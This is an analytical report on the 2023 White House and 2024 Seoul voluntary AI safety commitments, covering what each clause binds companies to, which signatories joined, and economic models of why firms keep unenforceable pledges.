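# Voluntary AI safety commitments in place of binding rules: the 2023 White House and 2024 Seoul pledges

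## What governments asked of AI companies in 2023 and 2024, and why they did not legislate first

In 2023 and 2024 the governments of the United States, the United Kingdom and South Korea asked the companies that build the most capable AI systems to make public promises about safety. The White House announced the first set of promises in July 2023 with seven companies, and sixteen had joined a year later. The British and South Korean governments announced the second set at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 with sixteen companies, and twenty had joined by February 2025. Neither set is law or carries a penalty for companies that break their promises.

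American and British leaders said at the time that laws would have to follow. So anyone judging such a pledge, or drafting the next one, needs to know whether the 2023 and 2024 pledges gave governments useful time to learn what the laws should contain, or mainly delayed legislation.

### The basic terms

In this report, a voluntary commitment is a public promise by a company to a government that creates no legal duty and carries no penalty of its own. A company that has agreed to a set of commitments is a signatory. A binding rule is a duty set by statute, regulation or legally effective order that a public authority or court can enforce. If a developer promises outside testing before each release and then ships a model without it, officials can complain and newspapers can report it. If a binding rule required the testing, a regulator might also fine the company or block the release.

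In the United States, a voluntary pledge can carry some legal force under existing law. *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023), from the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, points out that the Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive business practices and has treated some broken public promises as deception.

Both sets of promises concern frontier AI. *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024), a British government paper, defines this as highly capable general-purpose models that can do a wide variety of tasks and match or exceed the most advanced models of the day. The definition is relative, so the models it covers keep changing. OpenAI's GPT-4 was the best general-purpose system in July 2023, according to Tim Fist, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, but it has long since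 stopped meeting the definition.

Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system, or trying to get harmful answers out of it, so that the developer finds the weaknesses before someone hostile does. Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training. Fist described them in CNAS's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) as a software file of billions to trillions of numbers that contain the model's abilities. Anyone who has the file can run the model and retrain it to remove its safeguards. Fist's colleague Paul Scharre noted that after Meta released Llama 2, an uncensored version of one variant appeared online within a day.

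A safety framework is a company's published policy on how it will assess and limit severe risks from its frontier models. METR, a non-profit that evaluates such models, listed the usual contents in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. They include when and how often the company will test, who oversees the policy, and the conditions under which the company would stop deploying or developing a model. Most of these depend on thresholds, which are levels of capability or risk, defined in advance, beyond which the company says it will add safeguards or stop. One example would be the ability to give an untrained person real help in making a biological weapon.

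### From the White House to Seoul

| Date | Occasion | Companies that agreed |
|---|---|---|
| 21 July 2023 | White House | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI |
| 12 September 2023 | White House, second round | Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI, Stability |
| 21 May 2024 | AI Seoul Summit | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, G42, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, Technology Innovation Institute, xAI, Zhipu |
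| 26 July 2024 | White House | Apple |
| 7 February 2025 | Additions to the Seoul list | 01.AI, Magic, MiniMax, Nvidia |

President Biden announced the first commitments alongside the leaders of the seven companies making them. The companies promised, among other things, to test models before release, protect model weights and develop ways of marking AI-generated content. The archive AGORA holds the fact sheet as *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Fist thought that these seven already included most of the firms with the expertise and computing power to build frontier systems. The eight companies that the White House added in September mainly broadened the range of businesses involved, and included a chip designer and several sellers of business software.

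Apple signed the voluntary commitments much later, after Biden had issued an executive order on AI in the autumn of 2023. Officials described the order as building on the commitments. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024) reported Apple's signature together with progress under the order.

Britain took up the American pledges and extended them. Before the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, wrote to seven frontier companies asking them to publish their safety policies, and all seven did. Her department published *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) to show what such a policy might contain. At the summit, 28 countries and the European Union agreed the Bletchley Declaration on the risks of frontier AI, and leading companies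 pledged to give government testers access to their models. The testers would work at AI safety institutes. Britain set up the first, now called the AI Security Institute; its American counterpart is now called CAISI.

Six months later, at Seoul, the companies made stronger written commitments. Those without a safety framework agreed to publish one before the next summit, in France in early 2025. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds, which this report calls the halt promise. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists the original sixteen companies.

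The list of signatories has changed once, when four companies joined and brought the total to twenty. The official record, the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), shows an update on 7 February 2025, days before the French summit. MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, identified the four companies, and METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a tracker of which signatories had published a framework, also includes them.

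Ten companies signed both the White House and Seoul pledges. The ten that signed only the Seoul pledge are three Chinese developers, two from the United Arab Emirates, two from South Korea, France's Mistral, and two American firms, xAI and Magic. The Chinese developer DeepSeek signed neither. Its app had caused Nvidia's share price to fall shortly before the last four companies joined the Seoul pledge.

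### Why the governments did not start with law

The American and British governments gave different reasons for not legislating first. American officials said that they wanted legislation but that it would take too long. British ministers said that it was too early to legislate.

In June 2023 Jeff Zients, the White House chief of staff, said in an interview that companies were working on commitments with the administration. The commitments were voluntary partly because of a worry that regulation would move too slowly for the technology, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Firms Plan New Privacy Commitments Soon, White House Says* (2023). The administration also lacked some of the powers it wanted, and Zients told Axios (2023) that Biden would push Congress for more authority and resources to regulate the industry. Congress was at an early stage. Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, had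 announced a framework as a blueprint for possible legislation, as the law firm Pillsbury noted.

Biden (2023), in *Remarks by President Biden on Artificial Intelligence*, called the commitments "a promising step" and said that managing the risk would take new laws, regulations and oversight. The September announcement called them an "important bridge to government action". They were to remain in effect until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force, so they would continue indefinitely if Congress never acted.

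In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, delivered a week before the Bletchley summit, Sunak (2023) said that Britain would not "rush to regulate". His government presumed in favour of innovation as a matter of principle, he said, and nobody could write sensible laws for something not yet fully understood. Britain would first build that understanding inside government, with £100 million for a new taskforce and then the safety institute.

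In the same speech, Sunak said that the only people testing AI for safety were the organisations developing it, that they had incentives to compete to build the best models quickest, and that the country should not rely on them to mark their own homework. On its face this is an argument for compulsion, but Sunak's answer was government testing. The government had no legal power to make a developer hand over an unreleased model, so this independent check depended on the companies' goodwill.

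Donelan's department explained the reasoning at more length in February 2024, in its response to a consultation on AI regulation. The UK government wrote that every country would eventually need legislation, "once understanding of risk has matured". It argued that binding measures introduced too soon could miss the real risks, go out of date quickly or stifle innovation. It also said that developers did not always know what a model could do before they tested it, and that voluntary measures would let officials test, learn and adapt the rules. Donelan (2024) told Parliament much the same on the day of publication, and added that early legislation might place undue burdens on businesses.

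This argument is serious because a statute is hard to amend, and one that fixed on the wrong test in 2023 could have tied regulators to it for years. But officials knew enough to outline a possible regime in the same response. It would place duties on the few developers of the most powerful general-purpose systems, whom officials would identify by the computing power used in training and by scores on tests of risky capabilities. The response also conceded that commercial incentives might not always match the public good, and that voluntary governance would get much harder if more firms reached the frontier. It listed conditions for legislating but did not set a date.

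South Korea's science minister, Lee Jong Ho, gave a different reason in Seoul. He said that no single country or company could make AI safe alone, and he hoped the commitments would become best practice across the global industry. Zhipu in Beijing and Mistral in Paris could sign the same pledge on the same day, whereas no legislature has authority over both. That is a reason to have an international pledge, but not to hold back domestic law alongside it.

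### First reactions

Few of the people who welcomed the pledges thought them sufficient. Scharre called the White House commitments a valuable first step that had to lead to binding regulation. Fist wanted companies to be able to prove that they had met them, especially on security, where a company can take a measure on paper without doing it well enough. Brandie Nonnecke, a technology-policy researcher at Berkeley, was more supportive. In *Three Reasons the White House AI Commitments Are a Game Changer* (2023), she acknowledged that it was easy to call them weak, vague and late, with the European Union about to pass a comprehensive law, but she defended them.

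After Seoul, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio praised the halt promise and said that other regulatory measures would obviously have to accompany it. Dan Hendrycks, safety adviser to the signatory xAI, said that the commitments helped lay the foundation for domestic regulation. Both statements appeared in the British government's press release, which was unlikely to include hostile opinions, so their references to regulation are more telling.

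Some critics doubted that companies would keep their promises, and others objected to who had shaped them. *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (O'Brien and Miller 2023, Associated Press) quoted James Steyer of the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, who said history suggested that many technology companies do not "walk the walk" on voluntary pledges. In *White House and big tech companies release commitments managing AI*, an NPR story carried by the radio station WFDD, Emory law professor Ifeoma Ajunwa said that people with a financial stake in AI should not be leading the conversation. The political economist Victor Menaldo worried in the same story that established firms could shape the rules to suit themselves while newcomers had no say. NPR also observed that the White House had no exact outline for holding companies to their commitments.

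In Britain the CBI, the main employers' organisation, welcomed Sunak's refusal to rush to regulate, though it also asked for support for "immediate effective governance" (CBI, 2023). Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute objected to the idea that lawmakers must wait until they understand the technology (University of Oxford, 2023).

### Interim measure or substitute

The pledges can be read either as an interim measure, meant to hold only until binding rules on the same matters exist, or as a substitute for those rules. A government may sincerely intend voluntary commitments to be temporary and still end up with a substitute because the binding rules never come.

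One argument for seeing the pledges as an interim measure is that governments could do little in mid-2023. No AI statute was ready in Washington, and the British government had only begun to build a team able to test a frontier model. A pledge could take effect immediately. It could also bring officials into contact with unreleased systems and get companies to write down what they would treat as dangerous. That could give later legislators something concrete to copy or correct.

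The argument that the pledges served as a substitute for legislation starts from incentives. A signing ceremony lets a government show action and lets companies present themselves as already governed, at the moment when public concern is highest and a law would be easiest to pass. The companies also help choose the wording. Once the pledge exists, anyone proposing a statute has to explain why the pledge isn't enough. *How Tech Companies Can Make Recent AI Commitments Count*, published in Tech Policy Press, warned early on that even improved commitments were "no substitute" for legislation and regulation.

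The two look identical on the day of signing, so statements of intent do little to tell them apart. Evidence about what happened afterwards can help more, though some of it is weaker than it looks.

We can judge what the public got while it waited by checking whether companies kept their promises. This is less useful for deciding between the readings, because a well-kept pledge may persuade legislators that they can leave the matter alone. The interim reading gains support if officials used what they learned from the pledges to draft rules, and if they could not have learned it as fast by compelling companies to cooperate. Laws are more direct evidence if they cover the same matters as the pledges. A statute on deepfakes, for example, would not replace a promise about halting dangerous models.

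Evidence of what would have happened without the pledges is the hardest to get. If Congress and Parliament would have passed nothing in those years anyway, the pledges caused little delay, even if companies kept them badly. But if a workable bill could have passed and the pledges made it seem less urgent, they may have been a poor substitute for it, however faithfully companies kept them.

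## What the two texts commit a company to do

People have to work out what a company promised before they can check whether it kept its pledge. Five questions help with each clause: whom does it bind, to do what, by when, who judges whether the company has done it, and what lets the company out? If a developer promises to publish the results of its biological-weapons tests on the day it releases a model, anyone can check its website that day. If it promises instead to prioritise research on biological risk, there is no deadline or minimum amount of research, and there is nobody to judge whether the company did enough.

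The scope of the testing commitment depends on which White House document one reads. *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) contains the full July commitments, and a fact sheet from the same day summarises them. In the fact sheet, which AGORA archives, the companies commit to testing their AI systems before release, with no limit on which systems. The full text covers only some models, a restriction that CNAS (2023) pointed out three days later. Only the fact sheet names the companies. OpenAI's *Moving AI governance forward* reproduced the commitments with their restrictions, so OpenAI clearly adopted the version in the full text.

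### Which models the White House commitments cover

Five of the eight commitments apply only to models "in scope". In July 2023 that meant generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", with GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and DALL-E 2 given as examples of that frontier. Models already on the market were therefore exempt, and Davis Wright Tremaine told its clients that the commitments would apply only to the next generation.

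The word "current" is ambiguous. If it refers to July 2023, the threshold stays at GPT-4, and nearly every later flagship model exceeds it. If it refers to the day of each release, these five commitments cover only a model more powerful than everything else on the market, and a company whose models were always second best could release them for years without the commitments ever applying. There is also no specified measure of "overall more powerful". If a model were the best at biology but mediocre at everything else, the company could reasonably say that it was out of scope.

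The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), the September text for the eight additional companies, changed the comparison to the most advanced model "produced by the company making the commitment". This suits companies that may never lead the industry, because each one's next flagship is in scope even if a competitor has a better model. But it leaves out a smaller model that a company releases alongside its flagship. It also excludes, presumably unintentionally, any model that a company sells to the public while keeping a stronger one in-house.

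The September document does not move the first seven companies to the new wording. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) avoided the difference in wording by judging every company on its flagship model.

### The eight White House commitments

| Commitment | What the company promises to do | What leaves it room |
|---|---|---|
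| 1. Red-teaming | Test new models with its own staff and outside experts | Major public releases only; no common tests |
| 2. Information sharing | Establish or join a forum for safety standards | "Work toward" sharing information on risks |
| 3. Security of model weights | Restrict access, detect insider threats, store weights securely | The company's own secrets are the yardstick |
| 4. Outside reporting of flaws | Offer bounties or prizes, or add AI to an existing bug bounty | No minimum reward |
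| 5. Marking AI content | Develop watermarks or records of origin, and a detection tool | Audio and visual content only; no date |
| 6. Public reports | Report on each significant new model | No deadline; some dangerous findings may stay private |
| 7. Research on societal risks | Support safety teams and research, privacy and child protection | "Generally"; no amount |
| 8. Society's greatest challenges | Support AI work on problems such as climate and cancer, and public education | No amount |

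Under the red-teaming commitment, companies are to give significant attention to biological, chemical and radiological risks, cyber capabilities, the use of tools and physical systems, self-replication, and bias and discrimination. The commitment is much less specific about the testing itself. *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House's AI Safeguards* (2023), a reading of the text by the law firm WilmerHale, noted that there was no common series of tests or benchmarks.

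*Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, written by Shaun Ee and Joe O'Brien for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, points out a larger gap. The paper observes that the companies did not say how red-team results would affect the decision to release a model, or whether outside experts would test the final version or an earlier one. A company could find that its model gives real help with a weapon, report this, release the model anyway and still meet commitments 1 and 6. The White House's introduction refers to a duty to make products safe first, but the list of commitments has no such rule.

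Outsiders can check one part of the information-sharing commitment, which is whether a company has joined or founded a forum. Four of the seven companies launched one, the Frontier Model Forum, within five days of the pledge. Outsiders have less basis for checking what happens inside it, because the text provides only that a forum "can" facilitate the sharing of information on risks. Bug bounties are easier to verify because they work only if outsiders know about them.

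The watermarking commitment covers audio and visual content, and Ee and O'Brien warned that this left out text-based disinformation. It also applies only to systems a company introduces after developing its watermark. The commitment sets no date for developing the watermark, so a company still working on it years later could say it had not broken the commitment.

The reporting commitment requires a report for each significant release in scope, which should cover safety evaluations, important limitations, effects on societal risks and the results of adversarial testing. WilmerHale's remark that the commitment fixes neither how often companies must report nor in how much detail is therefore slightly too harsh. But a company could publish the report months after the release, and it may hold back evaluations of dangerous capabilities if it thinks disclosing them would be irresponsible.

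The last two commitments are so general that it is hard to imagine a company breaking them. Wang and colleagues asked what would count as protecting children. It might mean stopping a model from producing abuse material or monitoring how young children use a chatbot, which are very different activities.

The September text loosened a few clauses further. Companies would red-team and share information only in ways consistent with privacy law, regulations and "contractual obligations", and they would attend to the listed risks only where relevant to the model. Companies choose many of their contracts, so a company could limit its promise through an agreement with a customer.

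### How long the White House commitments last

The White House pledge is written as an interim measure, since the companies "intend" it to last until regulations "covering substantially the same issues" come into force. But the clause leaves unclear who decides whether a regulation is close enough. A company might argue that the European Union's AI Act releases it from the pledge, and a critic could reply that only American law can do that. It is also unclear whether a law on red-teaming alone would end one commitment or all eight.

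Under the clause, a change of president does not affect the commitments. Donald Trump's administration rescinded Biden's executive order, but Wang and colleagues point out that nobody undid the commitments.

The text also has no procedure for leaving and does not require notice. OODA Loop's *Anthropic quietly removes Biden-era AI policy commitments from its website* relayed a finding by the watchdog group The Midas Project that Anthropic had removed the commitments from its website in early 2025 without announcing it. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, then said the company still intended to honour them, according to People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025). Before he said this, outsiders could only guess from the deletion whether Anthropic still stood by the commitments.

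### The Seoul commitments, paragraph by paragraph

Under the Seoul pledge, each company commits to publishing a safety framework, and eight numbered paragraphs describe how it will assess and limit severe risks. In the preamble, the companies also affirm a shortened version of the White House list as current best practices, so those that signed only in Seoul accepted the American commitments only in outline. The Seoul pledge covers more models than the July 2023 commitments because its definition of frontier AI includes models that only match the most advanced ones.

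**Paragraph I** requires a company to assess a model's risks before deploying it, but before and during training only "as appropriate". That phrase occurs four times in the eight paragraphs. The company decides what is appropriate, because the text gives that decision to nobody else.

**Paragraph II** requires companies to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately reduced. Companies should take advice from trusted actors, including their home governments "as appropriate", explain how they chose the thresholds and give specific examples. A note at the end of the UK government's text adds that it should be possible to assess whether a model has crossed a threshold.

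Each company sets its own risk thresholds. One might set its threshold at a model that helps an untrained person make a known biological weapon, and another at a model that helps experts design a new one. The same model could cross the first threshold but not the second, and both companies would have complied with paragraph II. In the UK government's press release, Yi Zeng, who directs the Center for Long-term AI in China, said that thresholds needed to be interoperable. Companies had no official standard to copy. According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, 27 nations agreed at the same summit only to start work on shared thresholds.

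**Paragraph III** requires companies to explain how they will choose and apply safeguards that keep risks within the thresholds, including security for unreleased weights.

In paragraph IV, companies agree to set out what they will do if a model reaches a risk threshold, and to continue only if "they assess" that the remaining risk would stay below it. They also promise that, "in the extreme", they will not develop or deploy a model at all if safeguards cannot keep its risks below the thresholds.

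The Seoul promise not to develop or deploy a model whose risks cannot be kept below a threshold goes well beyond the White House text, since it ties a test result to a decision and applies to development as well as release. However, the company itself sets the threshold, estimates the remaining risk and decides whether better safeguards are possible. The promise not to develop such a model is also hard to keep under paragraph I, which lets a company skip assessment during training if it considers this inappropriate. The company may then learn that a model is too dangerous only after building it. A company would clearly breach the promise only if it published a threshold, reported that its model exceeded it even with safeguards, and then released the model without first changing the threshold.

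Paragraph V of the Seoul text commits companies to keep investing in their ability to carry out the preceding commitments. Paragraph VI commits them to assign responsibilities and enough resources internally. Outsiders can see job titles and policies but cannot easily tell whether the resources are sufficient.

Under **Paragraph VII**, companies promise to be publicly transparent about how they carry out the first six paragraphs. They may withhold information if publishing it would increase risk, or would divulge "sensitive commercial information" to a degree disproportionate to the benefit to society. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, stresses that the commercial exception requires weighing costs and benefits, so commercial sensitivity alone isn't enough.

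His examples show that the weighing is hard. Competitors could use the dates of a training run to work out when to expect a new product, but the dates would also help schools, job centres and government testers to prepare. Companies often call their training data commercially sensitive, while critics allege that disclosure would reveal copyrighted material and support lawsuits. The company that holds the information does the weighing, and outsiders cannot repeat it without seeing what the company withheld.

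Companies should still give trusted actors the details they cannot publish. Belfield suggests that a company could tell the public whether its security is good enough to meet its commitments and give the specifics to its home government. The text defines a company's home government as the government of the country where it is headquartered. No signatory is headquartered in Britain, so the British safety institute will get these details only if companies choose to treat it as a trusted actor.

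Under **Paragraph VIII**, companies promise to explain how, "if at all", governments, academics and others take part in assessing risks and checking that the company follows its framework. A company that involves no outsiders can keep this promise by saying that it doesn't.

A revision clause in the preamble lets companies change their approaches "as detailed in paragraphs I-VIII" as the science changes, provided that they publish the changes and their reasons. On a narrow reading, a company may replace one test with a better one but must keep the halt promise. But the wording makes no exception for paragraph IV, so a company could also claim the right to drop the halt promise if it explained why. It would still be committed to managing risks effectively, but that commitment is too broad to test. The choice of reading matters in practice. *Also, Anthropic Removes a Core Safety Commitment*,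 a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reported that Anthropic had removed its commitment never to release catastrophically harmful AI. The clause clearly rules out silent changes, which anyone who keeps old copies of a framework can detect.

### Two clauses side by side

The five questions have very different answers for the promise to protect model weights and the promise to publish a safety framework, although both promises sound concrete.

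| Question | Securing model weights (White House) | Publishing a safety framework (Seoul) |
|---|---|---|
| Whom does it bind? | Signatories with models in scope | Every signatory |
| To do what? | Invest in safeguards against hackers and insiders | Publish a framework focused on severe risks |
| By when? | No date | The French summit in February 2025 |
| Who judges? | The company, which alone sees the evidence | Anyone who can read the document |
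| What lets the company out? | "Appropriately secure" has no definition | No exception for missing the date |

A theft of weights doesn't prove that a company broke the security promise, because a skilled attacker can defeat a company that invested heavily. A careless company may also avoid theft by luck. Better evidence would be an internal record showing that the company had no programme to detect insider threats, or that staff could access weights they didn't need for their jobs. Outsiders would normally see such a record only through a leak, an audit or an investigation.

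A company's insider-threat programme has to be consistent with the protection it gives its most valuable trade secrets, so a company that guards all its secrets poorly could meet the standard. Wang and colleagues divided the commitment into secure storage, an insider-threat programme and restricted access. They could look only for public evidence of each, and they accepted that fully disclosing security measures might weaken security.

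A reader can check the framework promise in a few minutes. A company that signed in May 2024 missed the deadline if it had not published a framework by the time the summit opened. In March 2025, METR listed twelve companies with published policies, and a reader can compare it with the list of signatories.

People can still disagree about whether a framework is good enough. A company might publish a page of principles and call it a framework, but paragraphs II to IV specify enough of the contents (thresholds, examples, and a procedure for when a model crosses a threshold) that a reader could see what was missing. The deadline also made little sense for the four late signatories, because nobody gave them a separate date.

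### Was the loose wording justified?

There were good reasons for leaving some things open. The White House text describes the evaluation of models as "an open area of scientific inquiry". The signatories ran very different businesses, so one detailed standard would have suited some of them badly. Gillian Hadfield, a professor at the University of Toronto, praised the flexibility of the Seoul commitments in the UK government's press release, and OpenAI's Anna Makanju welcomed the emphasis on refining approaches as the science advanced. Wang and colleagues criticize the White House wording but accept that voluntary measures let companies try different methods and pursue goals other than reducing their legal risk.

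Loose wording makes it hard to tell when a company has broken a promise. When two members of Wang's team separately judged whether companies had met each part of the White House commitments, they agreed at first in only 75.6% of cases, and the team named ambiguous wording as a core source of the disagreement. Companies and their critics have more reason to disagree than two colleagues do. Meta, for example, claimed to have met the information-sharing commitment by publishing material about its models, but Wang and colleagues counted only information that went beyond public disclosure. Vague wording also hurts a company that has kept its promise, because the company cannot prove it. Governments, too, learn little about whether a rule is workable by watching companies keep a promise that they could hardly break.

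Immature science is a good reason not to prescribe a particular test, but a commitment can still set a date and state what evidence would show that the company had acted. Wang and colleagues recommend stating the goal and the evidence that would suffice, with the technical detail in an appendix. Even for the security promise, an outside auditor could have confirmed by a fixed date that an insider-threat programme existed, without publishing how it worked. Some companies might have refused to sign a firmer text, but sixteen agreed in Seoul to publish safety frameworks by a deadline, while keeping almost complete freedom over what the frameworks would contain.

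## What makes companies keep promises that carry no penalty

A company that keeps a safety promise has to pay for testers and security staff and may have to delay a model's release, but the pledge itself sets no penalty for breaking it. Economists have studied the same problem since the 1990s, mostly in pollution control, where governments often accepted voluntary agreements from factories instead of passing new laws. Their main answer is that companies volunteer when they expect something worse if they refuse.

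### The threat of a law

Segerson and Miceli (1998), in *Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, analysed a regulator and a polluter who bargain over a voluntary agreement, knowing that a legislature may otherwise pass a law. A simplified version of their reasoning needs three quantities. L is what the law would cost the company. The regulatory threat, p, is the chance of that law as the company sees it. V is the cost of keeping the voluntary promise. A company that refuses to promise anything expects to lose p times L, and a company that makes the threat go away by promising loses V. So it accepts only if

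V ≤ p × L

Suppose a law would cost a developer 100. If the developer thinks the law has a 60% chance of passing, it will make a promise costing up to 60 to avoid the law. If it puts the chance at 10%, it will accept a cost of only 10, even though its product is just as dangerous.

A government may still gain from such a deal. In *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (1997), the working paper behind the article, Segerson and Miceli argued that voluntary agreements can cost less than mandatory rules because companies have more freedom in how they comply. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the law would produce 100 units of protection for its cost of 100, and that a company free to choose its own methods could provide the same protection for 80. With p at 0.6, a government that waits for the legislature can expect 60 units. The company is willing to spend up to 60, which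 buys 75 units at the lower rate. Any agreement between 60 and 75 units leaves both sides better off, and where they settle in that range depends on their bargaining skill.

When p is 0.1, the range is 10 to 12.5 units. Both sides can still call the agreement a success, although it provides at most an eighth of the protection the law would have. A government will settle for even less if it thinks an early law would be a bad one, as British ministers did in 2023.

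The formula assumes that signing removes the threat of a law. But the White House commitments were meant to last until regulation arrived, so signing was not supposed to prevent a law. If signing only lowers p from 0.6 to 0.4, it saves the company an expected 20, and the company has no reason to spend more than that on keeping its promises. If signing doesn't affect p at all, the company gains nothing in this model except a head start on work that the law will require. Anyone drafting an interim measure therefore has a reason to ask for things that a later law would probably require, since companies lose less by doing them early.

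A pledge can also weaken the reason to keep it. Suppose the developer signs a promise that costs 60 to keep when p is 0.6, and legislators are reassured and turn to other matters, so p falls to 0.1. Keeping the promise now costs 60 and leaves an expected loss of 10 from the remaining threat, or 70 in all. If the developer breaks the promise and the scandal pushes p back to 0.6, it expects to lose 60, so it is better off breaking the promise even if it gets caught. If outsiders can't see the breach, as with the White House commitment on securing model weights, p stays at 0.1 and the developer expects to lose only 10.

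Once companies have signed, the threat of a law encourages them to keep their promises only to the extent that breaking them makes a law more likely. American and British leaders did little to strengthen that link. Biden's call for new laws implied that they should come even if every company kept its promises, and neither he nor Sunak said that a law would follow if companies failed and would be delayed if they succeeded. After Donald Trump's administration rescinded Biden's executive order, companies had even less reason to expect federal rules. Nobody outside the companies knows how likely they thought a law was, though, and they also had to consider the European Union, which was about to pass a law whatever they promised in Washington.

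### When several companies share one threat

Each company pays to keep its own promises, but a law usually applies to the whole industry. A small developer might reason that its conduct will hardly affect what Congress does, and leave the others to satisfy legislators. *Voluntary Agreements with Industries* (Dawson and Segerson, 2000) models this problem with a group of polluters who face an emissions tax unless the industry as a whole reaches a target. Some companies in the model still have a reason to take part, because without them the industry would miss the target and they would have to pay the tax. The rest avoid the tax at the participants' expense.

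This is moderately good news for AI pledges. There are few frontier developers, and legislators would surely notice if OpenAI or Google openly abandoned its commitments. A small signatory could probably leave with much less effect.

The threat of a law can also come from voters and campaigners. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) presents a model in which people who want a law have to spend time and money to get it, and companies can do just enough voluntarily to make the effort not worthwhile. Suppose a law would be worth 100 to the public and a campaign for it would cost 40 (both figures are invented). The public would gain 60, so it campaigns. If companies first provide 65 of the 100 voluntarily, the law would add only 35, which is less than the campaign would cost. The public ends up with 65 instead of 60, and the companies avoid the law.

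Maxwell and colleagues also had evidence that companies respond to this pressure. They used growth in the membership of conservation groups as a sign of a rising threat, and found that a greater threat led companies to release fewer toxic chemicals. People can measure toxic releases, but when companies pledge to test their models thoroughly, campaigners have to guess how much protection they are getting. If they believe the promise is worth 65 when it is really worth 10, they will still stop campaigning.

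A weak threat of regulation may lead to a weak pledge, rather than the other way around. Lyon (2000), in *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, suggested that governments may use voluntary agreements as weak tools when political opposition makes an environmental tax impossible. The American commitments of 2023 fit this description fairly well. Officials may have asked for modest promises because they already had little to threaten companies with.

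### Reputation and rivals

Companies have reason to keep some promises even without a penalty, because doing so benefits them. In *Green Firms Bearing Gifts*, an article for the Cato Institute, Lyon mentioned the theory that pollution is often a symptom of inefficient production, so a company that cuts it also saves money. Protecting model weights from theft is similarly in a developer's interest, because they are among its most valuable assets. Red-teaming can save a company from an embarrassing launch. The halt promise from Seoul is very different, because a company loses nothing by it until a model turns out to be too dangerous, and then may have to give up a product on which it has already spent a fortune.

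Reputation can give companies a reason to keep a promise that doesn't pay for itself. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) lists boycotts, lawsuits and more trouble hiring among the pressures on companies that behave badly. It adds that the harm from a failure often falls on the whole industry, which weakens each company's own incentive.

Reputation matters only if people notice a breach and care about it. When the deletion of its White House commitments drew publicity, Anthropic reaffirmed them, which is easier than showing that it has complied. Anthropic also presents itself as a company that takes safety seriously, so such an accusation hurts it more than it would hurt a competitor that has never claimed to be careful. Most users can tell whether a chatbot writes good code, but not whether its developer tested whether it would help with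 biological weapons.

Competitors can make a company more or less likely to keep a promise. Once most large developers publish a safety framework, customers and journalists may ask why a company hasn't. Publishing one takes little effort, so this pressure may be enough. The pressure is much weaker when keeping a promise delays a product. If one company holds back a model for three months and its competitor doesn't, the competitor gets the customers. The company can persuade itself that keeping the promise would achieve nothing, because the world would get a model of similar ability anyway.

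An agreement among competitors to wait for each other might solve this, but competition law makes companies cautious about such agreements. It also limits how far an industry association can punish members that break a common code. Governments have more freedom to impose the same delay on everyone, which is one of the better arguments for a binding rule even when companies want to behave well.

### Staff, investors and public customers

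Unlike outsiders, employees can see whether a test took place and whether managers listened to the results. A developer also can't easily replace its best researchers. Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's work on controlling very capable AI, resigned in May 2024, days before the company signed the Seoul commitments. He wrote publicly that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products". His resignation was bad publicity for OpenAI, but it didn't force the company to do anything, and he could no longer see what happened inside it.

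Many employees also find it hard to speak out because they sign confidentiality agreements and may own shares whose value depends on the next release. Around the time of Leike's resignation, Vox revealed that OpenAI's exit agreements had threatened departing staff with the loss of vested equity if they criticised the company. OpenAI then dropped the provision. Legal protection for whistleblowers would make employee pressure more effective, but it would be a binding rule.

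Investors can refuse a company money or replace its board. They have more reason to care about a promise if breaking it could lead to a lawsuit or the loss of a large customer than if it would harm people who have no claim against the company. An investor profits if a risky release goes well and can lose at most what it put in, while other people could lose far more in a catastrophe. Investor pressure should therefore work better for promises to protect against theft than for promises to halt development.

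A government buying AI models could write a developer's promise into the purchase contract, making it a contractual duty to that government. For example, a ministry might require the developer to have an outside laboratory test any model it supplies, and keep the right to cancel if the tests don't happen. In the United States, a developer that knowingly made a false certification about those tests when claiming federal money could owe triple damages under the False Claims Act.

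Procurement affects only companies that want to sell to the government, and possibly only the model versions they sell to it. A developer could give the government a carefully tested model and release another to the public without the same tests. A threat to cancel a contract is also less convincing when only a few companies can supply what the government needs.

### When a broken promise counts as deception

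Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits unfair or deceptive practices in commerce. Under the FTC's 1983 policy, a statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably and likely to affect what they choose or do. The commission doesn't have to prove that the company intended to deceive.

A developer might say on its website that outside experts test every model for biological risk before release, and a hospital might choose its model partly for that reason. If the developer then releases a model without the tests, its statement is false, and the commission may have a case even though no statute required the tests. American companies have got into trouble this way over privacy policies they wrote voluntarily and then ignored.

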